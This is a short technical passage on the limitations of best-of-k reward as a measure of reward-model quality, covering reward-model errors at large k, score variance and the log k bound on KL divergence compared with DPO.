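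Best-of-$k$ reward has weaknesses that pass@k doesn't. As $k$ grows, it becomes more likely that the winning response scored highest because of an error in the reward model, so a separate reward model or human judges should check the selected responses. The measure also doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 0, 1 and 2 selects the same one as a model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, but the second model's reward variance is 10,000 times smaller, which can make policy-gradient training very slow. Razin and colleagues prove a related result, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

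Best-of-$k$ also covers only responses fairly close to the SFT model's usual behavior. Choosing the best of $k$ responses can make any response at most $k$ times as likely, so the KL divergence from the SFT model is at most $\log k$, or 4.2 for $k = 64$. In the summarization experiment by Song and colleagues, DPO reached a divergence of 69. A checkpoint's best-of-64 reward may therefore be a poor guide to its reward after DPO has moved it that far. It is even less relevant to offline DPO on pairs from other models, because the training responses may never appear in the checkpoint's own samples. A measure that uses the preference pairs is more sensible in that case.
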